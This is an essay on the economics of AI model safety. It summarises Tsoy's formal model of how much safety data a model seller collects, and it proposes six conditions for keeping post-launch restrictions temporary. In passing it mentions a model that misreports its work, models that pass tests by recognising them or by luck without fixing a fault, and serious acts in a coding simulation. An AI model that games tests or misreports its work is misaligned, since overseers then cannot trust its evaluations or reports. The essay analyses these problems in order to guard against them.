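Customers will also pay more for a better-behaved model only if they can recognise it. At rates like those in OpenAI's coding simulation, a company that runs 1,000 jobs a month would see roughly one serious act every six weeks with GPT-6 Astra and one every three weeks with GPT-5.6 Sol, if it noticed them at all. It would need years of its own experience to tell the models apart, so it has to rely on tests published by the seller or by outsiders. If a fault instead showed up in every tenth job, customers would find it within days and complain, which would give the developer a strong commercial reason to fix it.

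OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will sometimes choose a fix despite competition, though OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time.

### A model of the market

Tsoy sets out the argument about customers formally, in the model of a seller whose business customers bear the cost of its mistakes. The seller first decides how much safety data to collect, then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm may add safety training of its own before they all compete for consumers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

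*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *n* | Safety data the seller collects, which benefits every firm |
| *k* | Safety data the firm adds for itself |
| *ρ* | How well the seller's data suits the firm's tasks, between 0 and 1 |
| *β* | How quickly accidents become rarer as data increases |
| *a* | Cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model |
| *b* | Extra cost of accidents before any added training |

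Each firm aims for a fixed total amount of safety, so it does less when the seller does more. Competition generally makes firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others.

The formulas also show how far the seller's own investment falls short. As long as the firms still do some safety training of their own, the ratio of the seller's investment to the level that is best for the industry is

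(*φs*)^(1/(1 − *ρ*))

Here *φ* is the seller's bargaining power, from 0 to 1, and *s* depends on how the seller charges. For a fixed subscription, *s* is 1. It is lower for per-token fees because a higher token price raises a firm's production costs and makes it less competitive, which limits how much the seller can gain from the bargain. If *φ* and *ρ* are both 0.5, a subscription seller collects a quarter of the ideal amount of data. With ten firms whose products are moderate substitutes, a seller that charges by the token collects about a sixth. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from customers who pay by use, so on this account it has the weaker incentive.

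Tsoy finds that adding a rival seller lowers fees, because customers have a better alternative, but doesn't change the amount of safety investment. Open models have the same effect on firms that stay with the seller. A firm that switches to an open model has to do all the extra safety work itself, and generally ends up with less of it in total. If Tsoy's model described frontier AI well, competition among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would not be a reason for any of them to skip a fix.

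It probably doesn't, mainly because safety work in the model takes no time. The seller buys data at a fixed price and never misses a launch. In the estimate for Anthropic, counting the delay makes the work about 7.4 times as expensive. With *ρ* at 0.5, that would cut the seller's investment to about a fiftieth. This figure shouldn't be taken literally, since *ρ* is a guess and delay doesn't grow steadily with the amount of data. But it shows that a model without launch dates omits the largest cost in the 2026 cases.

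Two of the model's other assumptions fit the cases badly. It assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful, but OpenAI found it hard to keep GPT-6.1 Astra both persistent and within its scope. It also assumes that accident costs fall on the firms that buy the product, not on outsiders such as Hugging Face.

Tsoy finds that if a regulator only moves existing accident costs from the firms to the seller, safety investment stays the same, because the seller raises its fees to match. If the seller becomes liable for harm that nobody in the supply chain paid for before, such as damage to outsiders, investment usually rises, unless the liability is so heavy that it leaves too little profit to invest. Tsoy also finds that an enforceable minimum safety standard never reduces total investment in safety, though a very strict one could drive the seller out of the market.

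### Keeping a restriction temporary

Once the narrowed model is selling, the market gives a developer little reason to finish a fix, so the developer has to create that reason before launch. Six conditions would provide most of it.

| Condition | What the developer settles before launch | Sign that it is slipping |
|---|---|---|
| A named fault | The behaviour, the test that revealed it and the failure rate | Staff begin to describe the restriction as general caution |
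| A funded retraining plan | The people, the computing and the manager responsible | The computing goes to the next model |
| An end date | The day by which the retrained model must pass | A postponement without new test results |
| A test for each restriction | The tasks, the pass mark and the number of attempts | The pass mark changes after the results arrive |
| Outside review | A reviewer who sees the full results and can publish | The features return before the reviewer reports |
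| Withdrawal after failure | Who takes the model off sale and what customers use instead | The developer retires the predecessor early |

Naming the fault stops the developer from choosing a restriction that doesn't address it, such as limiting the tools of a model that misreports its work.

The end date should come before the next model is due. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's newest model for only 75 days, so a restriction planned for six months would probably outlast the model it applied to. The successor might then go on sale with the same fault and restriction, without anyone deciding to make either permanent. If the features return automatically on the end date, the developer can simply wait. A rule that automatically takes the narrowed model off sale on that date, unless its replacement has passed, would mean that each week of delay in the retraining brings the developer closer to losing the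 income.

Each restriction needs its own test because the features fail in different ways. A model that behaves well for two hours may not do so for eight, so the developer should test it on eight-hour jobs before allowing customers to run them. The developer should also limit the number of attempts, because a model that still has the fault and a 20% chance of passing by luck each time has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Fresh tasks for each attempt would make it harder to train the model to pass without fixing the fault. After a pass, the developer can return the feature to a small group of monitored customers first, in case the model passed only because it recognised the test.

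The outside evaluators that Anthropic has agreed to accept could do the review if they get the original transcripts and enough time to read them. A reviewer who sees only a summary two days before launch can do little more than check the arithmetic. The developer should also let reviewers publish disagreements without its approval. Otherwise, when no disagreement is published, customers can't tell whether the reviewer agreed or the developer kept the disagreement private.

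The condition a developer is most likely to abandon is withdrawing the narrowed model, because customers will depend on it by then. The developer can make withdrawal easier by telling customers the end date when they sign up and by keeping the predecessor on sale with its tools working. A few customers could practise moving their work back to the predecessor during the restricted period, so the developer learns how long it takes. If the developer retires the predecessor before the retrained model passes testing, customers will have nothing to go back to, and withdrawal will be much harder.
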